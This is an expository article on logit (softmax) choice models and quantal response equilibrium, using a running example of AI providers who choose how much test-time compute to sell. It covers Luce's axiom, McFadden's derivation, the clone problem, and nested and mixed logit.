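# Logit (softmax) choice in competitive markets: how noisy users divide demand among providers

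## Users, providers and the winner-take-all market

Logit choice, also called softmax choice, is a rule from economics and game theory for how users divide themselves among competing offers. Better offers attract more users, but even a poor offer attracts some, because users judge value with some error. The usual alternative assumes that every user finds the best offer, so the provider who makes it serves the entire market. The choice between these assumptions affects the prices providers charge, the quality they supply and whether the market stabilizes. Economists developed both assumptions for ordinary goods, and computer scientists now apply them to companies that sell access to AI models. The example used here is one such market.

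### The parts of the model

Each provider picks an action, such as a price to charge or a product to offer. The action determines the service's quality (its worth to a user in dollars), its price and its production cost. Quality minus price is the *value* of the offer, written V. Price minus cost is the provider's *margin* on one unit of service. Users compare values and can also choose no provider, which gives them the *abstention value*, V0.

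A *market share function* turns these values into a division of demand. It takes every provider's value, together with V0, and returns the fraction of demand that each provider serves and the fraction that goes unserved. A provider's payoff is then

payoff = market share × margin.

A provider that raises its price earns more from each user but offers less value, so it may serve fewer users. The market share function determines how many users, if any, it loses.

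*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the margin and models AI providers that care only about how many users they win. Shares sum to one, so in that model one provider's gain is always another's loss. This no longer holds when the payoff includes a margin, because a provider may benefit from giving up some users to earn more from the rest.

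*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which companies run large language models, charge for the output and earn a margin on it. Each provider chooses how much *test-time compute* to use, which is the computation a language model performs while it answers a query, for instance by writing out intermediate reasoning or by generating many answers and keeping the best. More compute usually makes answers better but also more expensive, since users pay for all the generated text, including intermediate text they never see. The paper assumes that a provider's margin grows with the amount of compute, which follows if the provider adds a fixed percentage to its costs. It also assumes that all users get the same value, on average, from a given offer, and it ignores reputation and reliability.

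Their introductory example has two providers, each with a low and a high compute mode, for a task such as diagnosing patients from medical records. Provider 1 answers correctly 70% of the time in low mode, at a cost of $0.25, and 90% of the time in high mode, at a cost of $1. Provider 2 has a less accurate low mode (50%, at $0.50) and a slightly more accurate but much more expensive high mode (95%, at $10). Both charge 25% more than their costs, and a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. For provider 1 in low mode, quality is therefore 70 × $0.02 = $1.40 and the price is 1.25 × $0.25 = $0.3125. That leaves the user a value of $1.0875 and the provider a margin of $0.0625. The other rows are calculated the same way.

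| Provider and mode | Quality | Cost | Price | Value (V) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 |
| Provider 1, high | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Provider 2, low | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 |
| Provider 2, high | $1.90 | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

In this example, V0 = 0 because a user who chooses no provider gets nothing and pays nothing. Nobody who compares values correctly would buy provider 2's high mode, which costs $12.50 and delivers accuracy worth $1.90.

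### Pure Nash equilibrium

To predict what the providers will do, the model needs a notion of rest. A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a list of actions, one definite action per provider, such that no provider can raise its own payoff by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. In symbols, if provider i plays aᵢ and the others play a₋ᵢ, then

Uᵢ(aᵢ; a₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(a′ᵢ; a₋ᵢ) for every provider i and every alternative action a′ᵢ,

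where U is the payoff. The definition does not require the outcome to be good for anyone. It rules out only profitable moves by a single provider, so two providers might both gain by moving together and still be in equilibrium.

A small example from Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrates the definition. Three providers must each give the same answer, 1 or 0, to a whole population. The correct answer is 1 for 60% of users and 0 for the other 40%. Users choose a provider that answers them correctly, and pick at random when several serve them equally well. If all three providers answer 1, each serves a third of the market. This is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could switch to 0 and serve 40%, leaving the other two with 30% each. The resulting split is an equilibrium. If one of the other two also switched to 0, its share would fall from 30% to 20%, and if the first provider switched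 back, its share would fall from 40% to a third.

Such a resting point need not exist. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, but it may require *mixed strategies*, in which a player draws its action at random with chosen probabilities. Mixed strategies are awkward in a model of a market, because companies do not normally choose what to sell at random. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, give an example with no pure equilibrium, in which platforms choose AI models for users with differing tastes. If each platform in turn switches to its best reply, the market cycles. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that the compute game, by contrast, always has at least one pure equilibrium.

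### When the best offer takes everything

Under the *winner-take-all rule*, also called hardmax, a provider's market share is 1 if its value exceeds V0 and every rival's value, and 0 otherwise. Wei and colleagues split users evenly among tied platforms, while Artola Velasco and colleagues assume that exact ties never occur. The rule shortens the analysis, and Wei and colleagues describe it as a standard simplification in work on how users select platforms.

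In the running example, provider 1 wins whatever provider 2 does, because its worse offer, at $0.55, still beats provider 2's better one, at $0.375. Provider 1 serves every query in either mode, so it picks high mode, where its margin is $0.25 rather than $0.0625. Provider 2 earns nothing in either mode, so it has no reason to prefer one. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, which differ only in provider 2's mode.

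This is a poor result for the market as a whole. *Welfare* here means the users' value plus the providers' profits. The price cancels out of that sum, because what a user pays a provider receives, and quality minus cost remains. With provider 1 serving everyone, welfare per query is $1.40 − $0.25 = $1.15 in low mode and $1.80 − $1.00 = $0.80 in high mode. The high mode adds 20 points of accuracy, worth $0.40, for an extra $0.75 of computation. Users lose $0.5375 by the switch and provider 1 gains $0.1875; the difference of $0.35 is pure waste. (The ratio of 1.15 to 0.80, about 1.44, is the example's *price of anarchy*, a common measure of what selfish behaviour costs.)

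Two features of the set-up produce the waste. First, the percentage markup makes an expensive answer more profitable than a cheap one. With a fixed dollar margin on every query, provider 1 would gain nothing from the high mode. Second, provider 1 can halve its users' value without losing any of them.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove a general version of this outcome. In every pure equilibrium with perfectly rational users, the provider that can offer the highest value (the dominant provider) serves all queries. It uses the most compute it can while still offering more value than any rival could. Competition forces it to beat the runner-up's best offer but does not guarantee users any value beyond that.

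### Why small differences matter too much

A problem with the winner-take-all rule is that a small improvement by the runner-up can change the outcome sharply. Suppose provider 2's low mode were 58% accurate instead of 50%, at the same cost and price. Its value would be $0.535, just short of provider 1's $0.55, and the outcome would not change. At 59%, its value would be $0.555, and provider 1 could no longer safely use its high mode, because every user would leave for an advantage of half a cent. The only pure equilibrium would then have both providers in low mode, with provider 2 still serving no one. Provider 1's payoff would drop from $0.25 to $0.0625, the users' value would nearly double, from $0.55 to $1.0875, and welfare would rise from $0.80 to $1.15.

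It is hard to believe that all users would notice a half-cent difference and act on it. Economists first met this objection in the theory of prices. Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929) traces the dispute to Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 imagined two owners of mineral springs selling identical water that cost nothing to produce. Cournot had each owner choose a quantity and found an equilibrium. In 1883 Joseph Bertrand replied that this equilibrium could not last, because either owner could cut the price slightly, take all of the other's business and nearly double their own profit. The other would then respond with a still lower price.

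Hotelling thought that the instability in Bertrand's model came from a largely unexamined assumption that all buyers deal with the cheapest seller. Real customers tolerate moderate price differences because they live nearer to one shop, like the way it does business, or find that its owner is "a fellow Elk or Baptist". A seller who raises the price slightly therefore loses only a few customers. Hotelling's model spread customers along a street of length 35, with one shop 4 units from one end and another 1 unit from the other, and made customers pay to carry their purchases home. At equilibrium the shops charge 36 and 34, and the more expensive one makes 18 of the 35 sales, whereas it would make none under a winner-take-all rule based only on price.

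Jumps also make it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists. A seller's profit falls abruptly when its price rises above the lowest price among its rivals, and Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, notes that the classic existence theorems, Nash's and a later one by Irving Glicksberg, do not cover games with such breaks. An equilibrium may still exist, and more recent theorems can often establish it. In the compute game each provider has only finitely many modes, so Nash's theorem does apply, but the jumps remain, as the step from 58% to 59% showed.

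*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that no single AI model dominates across use cases. This is weaker evidence against the winner-take-all rule than it may seem, because perfectly rational users with different needs would also choose different models. It does count against applying the rule to a whole market as if all users had the same needs.

### The logit rule

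Hotelling's customers make no mistakes. They split between the shops because they live in different places. The logit rule produces a similar gradual response even when every user faces the same values, by letting users err. Artola Velasco and colleagues use it as their second market share function, for users they call boundedly rational:

share of provider i = exp(βVᵢ) / (exp(βV0) + exp(βV1) + … + exp(βVN)).

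Here N is the number of providers, and the *rationality coefficient* β > 0 sets how strongly shares respond to differences in value. The share of users who abstain has the same form, with exp(βV0) as the numerator. In the running example V0 = 0, so exp(βV0) = 1.

Every provider now serves some users, and a small change in any value shifts the shares only slightly. Provider 1 can still earn four times as much per query in high mode, but it now loses part of its market if it chooses that mode.

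## The logit rule and what its coefficient measures

Suppose that provider 2 stays in low mode and β is 1. Provider 1 then serves 55% of demand in low mode and 41% in high mode, so high mode still pays better. The size of this drop in demand depends on the exponential formula and on β, and neither is obvious. The formula has two standard derivations. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from a condition on the odds between options, and the economist Daniel McFadden started from the assumption that people choose the option with the highest noisy value.

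### Luce's axiom

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace Luce's approach to experiments in which people compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. The answers followed the difference in intensity, but with some randomness when the difference was small. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), Luce proposed that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If users choose provider 1 twice as often as provider 2 when only those two exist, they still choose it twice as often after a third provider enters. This property is known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Writing P(x; B) for the probability of choosing x from a set of options B, it requires

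P(x; {x, y}) / P(y; {x, y}) = P(x; B) / P(y; B) for every set B that contains x and y.

Luce's own version of the axiom, which *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) shows to be equivalent, splits a choice into two stages. The chance of choosing an option from a long list equals the chance that the choice falls within a shorter list containing that option, times the chance of choosing the option when only the shorter list is available. For example, at β = 1, 76% of users in the running example buy from one of the two providers. If all users had to buy, 54% would choose provider 1, so provider 1's share is 0.76 × 0.54, or about 41%.

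The derivation needs one more assumption, that every option has some chance of being chosen. Take abstaining as the benchmark and give it a weight of 1. Give each provider a weight w equal to the odds that a user chooses it over abstaining. By the axiom, these odds are the same in every set of options, so the odds between any two providers are the ratio of their weights. Since the probabilities must add up to one,

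P(x; B) = w(x) / (sum of the weights of all options in B).

In the running example at β = 1, the weights are 1.73 for provider 1, 1.45 for provider 2 and 1 for abstaining. They sum to 4.19, so provider 1's share is again 1.73 / 4.19, or 41%. The classic versions of this result assume data on every possible set of options, or at least on every pair, which real datasets rarely contain. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) extends the result to any collection of sets.

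Nothing so far ties the weight to a value in dollars. The simplest link would use the value itself as the weight, as Luce's simplest model does with the intensity of a light. Goeree and colleagues point out two drawbacks. First, a negative value, such as the −$10.60 that provider 2's high mode is worth to users, produces negative probabilities. (Users would also never abstain, because abstaining is worth zero.) Second, adding the same amount to every value changes the shares. With only the two providers to choose from, provider 1 would get 0.55 / 0.925, or 59%. If both providers gave each customer a $1 rebate, provider 1's share would fall to 1.55 / 2.925, or 53%, although its advantage would still be 17.5 cents.

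Exponential weights, w = exp(βV), solve both problems. They are always positive, and adding a constant c to every value multiplies every weight by exp(βc), which cancels when the shares are computed. No other continuous function solves both. If adding c never changes the odds, then w(V + c) / w(c) must equal w(V) / w(0). Setting w(0) = 1 gives w(V + c) = w(V) × w(c), which only exponentials satisfy. *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit* shows more generally that positivity and independence alone leave an unknown function of value inside the exponential, and that insensitivity to added constants is the main condition that makes that function linear. The axioms do not determine the constant β.

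### Users who see value with an error

McFadden's derivation dates from *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper that appeared in print in 1974. Here each user always picks the option that looks best, but option i looks worth Vᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error. Abstaining has an error too. (Whether ε is a mistake or a personal taste makes no difference to the shares, though it does to welfare.) The errors are independent of one another, and each follows a *Gumbel distribution*, also called the type I extreme value distribution:

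Pr(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−βt)).

The share of provider i follows in four steps.

1. Suppose provider i's offer looks worth u to a user. Option j looks worse if εⱼ is below u − Vⱼ, which has probability exp(−exp(βVⱼ) × exp(−βu)).
2. Because the errors are independent, the chance that every other option looks worse is the product of these probabilities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is exp(−R × exp(−βu)), where R is the sum of exp(βVⱼ) over all the other options.
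3. The probability density of provider i's offer looking worth exactly u is β × exp(βVᵢ) × exp(−βu) × exp(−exp(βVᵢ) × exp(−βu)). Multiplying this by the result of step 2 gives β × exp(βVᵢ) × exp(−βu) × exp(−S × exp(−βu)), where S is the sum of exp(βV) over all options, including i.
4. Integrate over every possible u. With the substitution t = exp(−βu), the integral becomes exp(βVᵢ) times the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. The share is therefore exp(βVᵢ) / S, the logit formula.

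Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* gives a shorter derivation that also shows why the Gumbel distribution is convenient. The highest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same β is also a Gumbel variable, so a provider's rivals can be treated as a single rival with a value of (1/β) × ln(sum of their exp(βV)). At β = 1, provider 2 and abstaining are together equivalent to one option worth $0.90, which is more than either is worth alone ($0.375 and zero) because the user has two chances to overrate an option.

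McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, states that independent and identically distributed errors produce Luce's formula only if they follow the Gumbel distribution. He credits A. Marley with an earlier proof that Gumbel errors are sufficient. McFadden calls the distribution "Weibull", a name that Heckman (2023) corrects in *Probabilistic Choice Models*.

### What β measures

Each error has variance π²/(6β²), so its standard deviation is about 1.28/β. A larger β means smaller errors. At β = 1, the standard deviation is about $1.28, much larger than provider 1's advantage of 17.5 cents. At β = 50, it is under three cents. The table gives the resulting shares with provider 1 in high mode and provider 2 in low mode.

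| β (per dollar) | Standard deviation of the error | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.28 | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| 10 | $0.13 | 85% | 15% | 0.35% |
| 50 | $0.03 | 99.98% | 0.02% | almost none |

The Gumbel distribution is lopsided. At β = 1, a user has about a 5% chance of overrating an offer by more than $3, but only about two chances in a billion of underrating it by that much. But a choice depends only on the difference between errors, and the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, which is symmetric.

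Dividing one provider's share by another's gives a direct interpretation of β:

ln(s₁ / s₂) = β × (V₁ − V₂).

The left side is the *log-odds* between the two providers. With a gap of 17.5 cents, β = 10 gives log-odds of 1.75, so provider 1 gets about 5.8 customers for each one provider 2 gets. At β = 1 the ratio is 1.2, and at β = 50 it is over 6,000.

Log-odds have no unit, so β must have the unit "per dollar" to cancel the dollars in the value gap. Measuring value in cents makes every value 100 times as large, so a β of 10 per dollar becomes 0.1 for each cent. Whether a β is high or low therefore depends on the size of the value gaps. Artola Velasco and colleagues set β to 1,000 in one of their simulated markets, where a percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.008. One extra point at the same price raises the log-odds of choosing a provider by 8, which multiplies the odds by about 3,000.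 These users make almost no mistakes about accuracy, but they would still often misjudge a difference of a hundredth of a cent.

The unit also matters when a model moves from cheap services to expensive ones. If every quality and price rises tenfold while β stays the same, users' errors stay the same size in dollars, so they choose much more accurately. If their errors also grow tenfold, β has to fall to a tenth. The formula allows either assumption, so the modeller has to choose one.

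Many textbook treatments omit β. Heckman, for example, sets the scale of the errors to 1. The values then absorb the coefficient and are measured in units of noise instead of dollars.

### How shares respond to a change in value

Differentiating the logit formula gives the effect of a small improvement. If provider i raises its own value, its share s rises at the rate

βsᵢ(1 − sᵢ),

and if rival j raises its value, provider i's share falls at the rate βsᵢsⱼ.

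A provider's demand responds most strongly to its own value, at a rate of β/4, when it serves half the market. The response is weak when almost nobody or nearly everybody chooses that provider. In the running example, an extra cent of value would bring provider 1 about 0.24 percentage points of demand at β = 1, about 1.3 points at β = 10, and less than a hundredth of a point at β = 50. Raising β therefore concentrates sensitivity around ties rather than increasing it for every provider, and provider 1's lead of 17.5 cents is far from a tie once β reaches 50.

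The second formula shows where a provider's new customers come from. When provider 1 improves slightly at β = 1, about 59% of its new customers come from provider 2 and 41% from users who had abstained, in proportion to the sizes of those two groups (35 to 24). Under the logit rule, a provider takes customers from the other options in proportion to their shares, however similar or different the services are. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives again, and it is implausible in many markets. A cheaper medical chatbot would probably take more users from other medical chatbots than from an image generator of the same size.

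### The clone problem

The weakness is clearest when a provider duplicates its own service. Suppose two providers offer equal value and every user buys from one of them, so each serves half the market. If the first provider lists an identical service under a second name, the three listings have equal weights at every β, and the first provider's share rises to two thirds. The second provider loses a third of its customers, although the extra listing offers users nothing new.

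In the running example, listing provider 1's product under two names would raise the provider's share at β = 1 from 41% to 59%. It would also cut the share of users who abstain from 24% to 17%, even though the second name adds no new product.

The economist Gerard Debreu first raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). In the usual version, recounted in *Debreu's choice model*, a commuter can travel by car or by blue bus. Adding an otherwise identical red bus should halve the blue bus's share and leave the car's unchanged. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) give a similar numerical example in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*. A traveller chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time, whatever the bus's colour. With three buses and one train,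 the traveller might reasonably choose each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. Weights of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train reproduce the 60%, but with three buses they give the train only 2/11, or 18%. AI systems that use softmax to pick from a list of options have the same fault, which *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) measures as "option splitting".

McFadden's derivation locates the problem in the independence of the errors. A user who overrates the blue bus should overrate the red one too, but the logit rule gives the red bus a fresh error. The owner of two identical listings gets two chances for a user to overrate the service and loses nothing if the user underrates one of them. By Bierlaire's formula for the highest of several Gumbel variables, a second listing is worth as much to the provider as an improvement of ln(2)/β. That is 69 cents at β = 1 and 7 cents at β = 10. (If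 the errors really do belong to the listing, as when users click on a page of results more or less at random, two thirds may even be the right answer.)

The problem remains if another distribution replaces the Gumbel, because with any independent and identically distributed errors, three options of equal value must each get a third by symmetry. McFadden concludes more broadly that no formula can avoid the problem if it uses only the average value of each option and ignores how similar the options are. This conclusion applies to every market share function of the kind defined earlier. If a model of competition lets providers decide how many products to list, the logit rule rewards them for listing duplicates.

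Economists have kept using the rule partly because independence is convenient. Heckman notes that estimates from existing products can predict the demand for a new one, given its characteristics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that researchers can estimate the parameters for two options using only the people who chose one or the other. Jerry Hausman and McFadden devised a test based on this property in 1984. If independence holds, estimates from a subset of the options should not differ systematically from estimates that use all of them.

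*Nested logit* repairs the problem by letting similar options share part of their errors. The modeller sorts options into groups, or nests, and a parameter σ between 0 and 1 measures how closely the errors within a nest go together. A nest's total weight is

(sum of exp(βV / (1 − σ)) over its members)^(1 − σ).

For two identical services, this equals 2^(1 − σ) × exp(βV). At σ = 0, the rule is ordinary logit and the nest has twice the weight of a single service. As σ approaches 1, the nest's weight falls to that of a single service. In the example with equal providers, the provider with the copy gets 67% at σ = 0, 59% at σ = 0.5 and close to 50% when σ is near 1. Users still follow a logit rule inside a nest, but with the larger coefficient β/(1 − σ), so they compare similar services more accurately than dissimilar ones. When σ is near 1, almost nobody chooses the slightly worse of two near-identical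 services.

Deciding which options belong in a nest is difficult. Gul and colleagues argue that physical similarity cannot determine the groups, since a traveller who cares about colour does not regard a red and a blue bus as duplicates. They propose inferring the groups from behaviour. In their *attribute rule*, a person first uses a formula like Luce's to pick an attribute, such as "bus", and then picks an option that has it. This rule reproduces the 20% for each bus and 40% for the train.

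*Mixed logit* keeps independent errors but drops the assumption that all users assign the same values. Each group of users follows its own logit rule, and the market share is the average over groups. Suppose half of the users value the first provider's service $1 more than the second's, and the other half value it $1 less. The market splits evenly. At β = 10, adding an identical copy of the first provider's service leaves that provider's total at almost exactly 50%, because nearly all the users who prefer the service had already chosen it and the others still choose the second provider. At β = 1, the copy still raises the total to 63%. Mixed logit solves the clone problem only to the extent that lasting differences between users, rather than fresh errors, drive their choices. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a proof by McFadden and Kenneth Train that mixed logit can approximate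 any well-behaved model of this type as closely as one likes, although applications usually require simulation.

### Other ways to model noisy choice

The crudest alternative to the logit rule is a fixed error rate, where users pick the best option most of the time and otherwise choose at random. Suppose they choose at random on 10% of queries, picking each of the three options equally often. Provider 1 then gets 93.3% of demand, while provider 2 and abstaining get 3.3% each. These shares do not depend on how much worse provider 2 is, so it could switch to its high mode, priced at $12.50, without losing any users. Since its margin would rise from $0.125 to $2.50, it would switch. Under the logit rule at β = 1, only about nine users in a million would choose provider 2 in that mode. Goeree and colleagues consider this a basic advantage of models in which serious errors are rarer than minor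 ones. A fixed error rate also keeps the jump in demand found under the winner-take-all rule, because 90% of demand still moves when one provider becomes slightly better than another.

*Probit* replaces the Gumbel errors with normally distributed ones, an idea that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. With two options, the results are close to logit. If users could choose only between providers 1 and 2, logit at β = 10 would give provider 1 85% of demand, and probit with errors of the same standard deviation would give it 83%. The models differ more in how often users make large mistakes. When one offer is a dollar better, about 45 users in a million choose the worse one under logit, compared with about 0.02 in a million under probit.

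Probit with independent errors has essentially the same clone problem as logit, as both McFadden and Heckman note. Probit's advantage is that its normal errors can easily be correlated. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, used this to build a model without the independence restriction. But probit is harder to compute because it has no simple formula for three or more options, and in 1976 McFadden regarded it as impractical for more than four. Simulation methods later eased that limit, but logit remains much easier to use in theoretical work, where the shares have to go into further equations.

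The last alternative stays closer to Luce's original ratio. Instead of putting values into an exponential, it raises them to a power λ:

share of provider i = Vᵢ^λ / (sum of V^λ over all options).

This power form is a logit rule applied to the logarithm of value, so demand depends on the ratios of values instead of their differences. Doubling every value changes nothing, and λ has no unit. That could suit a market in which users think in percentages, where a 10-cent advantage is important on a 50-cent service and trivial on a $50 one. But the power form has the same drawbacks as the plain ratio: it requires positive values, and its results depend on where zero is set. With λ = 5 and only two providers, provider 1 would get 87% of demand in the running example, and a $1 rebate from both providers would reduce that to 65%. The exponential form fits better here because value is quality minus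 price, which is often negative and has no natural lower limit.

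## Quantal response equilibrium, and markets where only users err

So far, the values in the logit formula have been fixed, and a user misjudges the offers slightly before picking one. In a game, the value of an action also depends on what the other players do, and they may make mistakes too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines equilibrium for this case. Models of markets with noisy users often borrow the theory's name and formula, but many need only part of it.

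### Noisy replies to noisy players

In a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), each player picks actions with probabilities that rise with their expected payoffs. In the logit version, a player with two actions, A and B, chooses A with probability

P(A) = exp(βU(A)) / (exp(βU(A)) + exp(βU(B))),

where U is the expected payoff, averaged over everything the other players might do. This looks just like the formula for market shares. But as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out, it is not yet a solution, because the payoffs on the right depend on the other players' probabilities, which depend in turn on P(A). An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies every player's equation at once. If you use those probabilities to calculate the expected payoffs, and put the payoffs into the logit rule, you get the same probabilities back. Mathematicians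 call this a *fixed point*.

Each player in a QRE therefore knows how often the others make each mistake, and errs only in responding to that knowledge.

A version of matching pennies shows how quantal response equilibrium differs from Nash equilibrium. Two players, Row and Column, each choose heads or tails. Column gets 2 if the coins differ and 1 if they match. Row gets 1 if they differ, 2 if both show tails and X if both show heads. Goeree and colleagues use X = 10 in their 2018 introduction to the theory.

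In the mixed Nash equilibrium, a higher X does not make Row play heads more often, although intuition suggests it should. Each player is willing to randomise only if heads and tails give them the same expected payoff. Column's payoffs do not depend on X, so Row must play heads exactly half the time to keep Column indifferent, whatever X is. To keep Row indifferent as X changes, Column plays tails with probability 1 − 1/X, which is 50% when X is 2 and 90% when X is 10.

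For the QRE, let h be the probability that Row plays heads and t the probability that Column plays tails. Heads then earns Row X(1 − t) − 1 more than tails does, and tails earns Column 2h − 1 more than heads does. The logit rule turns these differences into two equations:

h = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(X(1 − t) − 1)))

t = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2h − 1))).

They have no neat algebraic solution, but a spreadsheet can solve them. The table gives the results for β = 1.

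| X | Row plays heads: Nash | Row plays heads: QRE | Column plays tails: Nash | Column plays tails: QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 72% | 80% | 61% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 90% | 69% |

The last row is easy to check. If Column plays tails 69% of the time, heads is worth about 2.13 more to Row than tails, so under the logit rule Row chooses heads 89% of the time. If Row plays heads 89% of the time, tails is worth about 0.79 more to Column than heads, so Column chooses tails 69% of the time.

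This *own-payoff effect* does not depend on the logit formula. Goeree and colleagues proved in 2005 that it holds for any smooth rule in which an action becomes more likely as its payoff rises. Suppose X went up and Row did not play heads more often. Column would then have no new reason to play tails. But heads would now pay Row more than before, so Row would play it more often, which contradicts the assumption. (People in experiments do play heads more than half the time when X is high.)

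### Why a QRE always exists

In matching pennies, you can see the reason on a graph. Each value of h determines Column's noisy reply, and Row's noisy reply to that gives a new value of h. If we plot the new value against the old one, the curve is above zero when the old value is zero and below one when the old value is one. The curve has no breaks, so it must cross the diagonal, where the new and old values are equal, and that crossing is a QRE.

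If both players chose exact best replies, the curve would drop abruptly from one to zero at one half. When Row plays heads slightly less than half the time, Column's best reply is heads, and Row's best reply to that is heads for certain. When Row plays heads slightly more than half the time, the same two steps lead to tails for certain. The curve therefore jumps over the diagonal, which is why matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium.

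With more players and actions, the same argument requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has a fixed point. The players' lists of choice probabilities form such a set, and their noisy replies are continuous in those probabilities, so every finite game has a QRE.

A game always has at least one quantal response equilibrium, but it may have several. Suppose two colleagues each choose high or low effort on a joint project. Low effort gives a payoff of 0.6 regardless of the colleague's choice, while high effort gives 1.2 if the colleague also chooses high effort and 0.2 if not. At β = 1, there is only one equilibrium in which both behave alike, and each chooses high effort 53% of the time. At β = 10, there are three such equilibria, in which each chooses high effort about 2%, 33% or 99.7% of the time.

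### Users who choose among posted offers

A user choosing an AI provider faces a simpler problem than Row or Column, because the offers have already been made and their value does not depend on other users' choices. The right-hand side of the logit formula therefore contains only known numbers, and the formula gives the shares directly. Users need no beliefs about one another, and there is no fixed point to find among them.

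Only the providers in the model act strategically. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper for their boundedly rational users, but they study a pure Nash equilibrium among providers. Each provider knows β, calculates exactly how many users it would lose by offering less value, and chooses the most profitable action without error.

For the running example at β = 1, the payoffs in cents per query are as follows, with provider 1's payoff first.

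| | Provider 2, low | Provider 2, high |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 3.4, 3.4 | 4.7, 0.002 |
| Provider 1, high | 10.3, 4.3 | 15.9, 0.002 |

Provider 1 earns more in high mode whatever provider 2 does, and provider 2 earns more in low mode whatever provider 1 does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore high mode for provider 1 and low mode for provider 2. Provider 2 was indifferent between its modes under the winner-take-all rule, but it prefers its better offer when users are noisy.

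Foreseeing other people's errors can change what an exact optimiser should do. The centipede game, which Goeree and colleagues analyse, is an extreme case. Two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. At the last turn, player 2 can take $3.20 and leave $0.80 for player 1, or pass, which gives player 1 $6.40 and player 2 $1.60. A player 2 who never errs will take, so player 1, moving just before, should take $1.60 rather than pass and get $0.80. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiment, however, players at the last turn passed 25% of the time. Against such opponents, passing is worth an average of 0.75 × $0.80 + 0.25 × $6.40 = $2.20 to player 1, so a perfectly rational player 1 should pass. Providers facing logit demand reason the same way, since they make no errors themselves but profit from their users' errors.

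The users' side stays simple only while users do not affect one another. Suppose provider 1's service slows down as it gets busier, so that its value in high mode is $0.55 minus $0.50 times its market share. At its old share of 41%, the offer would be worth about 34 cents, which would attract only 37% of users. The share therefore appears on both sides of the formula, and the share that solves it (also 37%, after rounding) is a QRE among users. The share also appears on both sides for services that become more useful as more people join. Because each user makes these services more attractive to others, they can have several equilibria, as in the example of the two colleagues.

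### Sellers who err

Economists have also studied the opposite case, in which buyers always find the lowest price and sellers make the mistakes. In this Bertrand market, several sellers offer an identical product, and the seller with the lowest price gets the sale. This case requires the full QRE model, because a seller's expected profit from a price depends on how often rivals charge less.

Errors of this kind can move average prices away from the Nash prediction, not just scatter prices around it. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment by Capra and others in which two sellers choose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sells one unit. The other has to match the lower price and sells a fraction of a unit, 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the treatment. Undercutting always pays, so the Nash price is 60 in both treatments. But if a rival charges 100, a seller who mistakenly asks for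 160 still earns 80 when the fraction is 0.8, and only 20 when it is 0.2. When overpricing loses little money, sellers do it often, and their rivals then gain by charging more as well. With a coefficient estimated from a different game, the logit QRE predicts average prices of 128 in the 0.8 treatment and 78 in the 0.2 treatment. The averages in the experiment were 121 and about 68.

Adding sellers to a Bertrand market ought to lower prices. Whether it does so in a QRE depends on the formula for the errors. Wu (2013), in *Essays on Pricing and Learning in Bertrand Markets*, considers n sellers with no costs who choose prices from 0 to 100. If F(p) is the chance that a given rival charges p or less, a seller who charges p has an expected profit of

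π(p) = p × (1 − F(p))^(n − 1).

Sellers who never erred would all charge zero. Wu compares logit errors, where the probability of a price is proportional to exp(βπ(p)), with the power form, where it is proportional to π(p)^λ. With β and λ both set to 0.15, increasing the number of sellers from two to five lowers the average price from 49.2 to 33.6 under the power form but raises it from 37.8 to 42.5 under logit. Bayer, Dong and Wu (2019), in *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*, later published the general result that more sellers reduce the average posted price under the power form and can increase it under logit.

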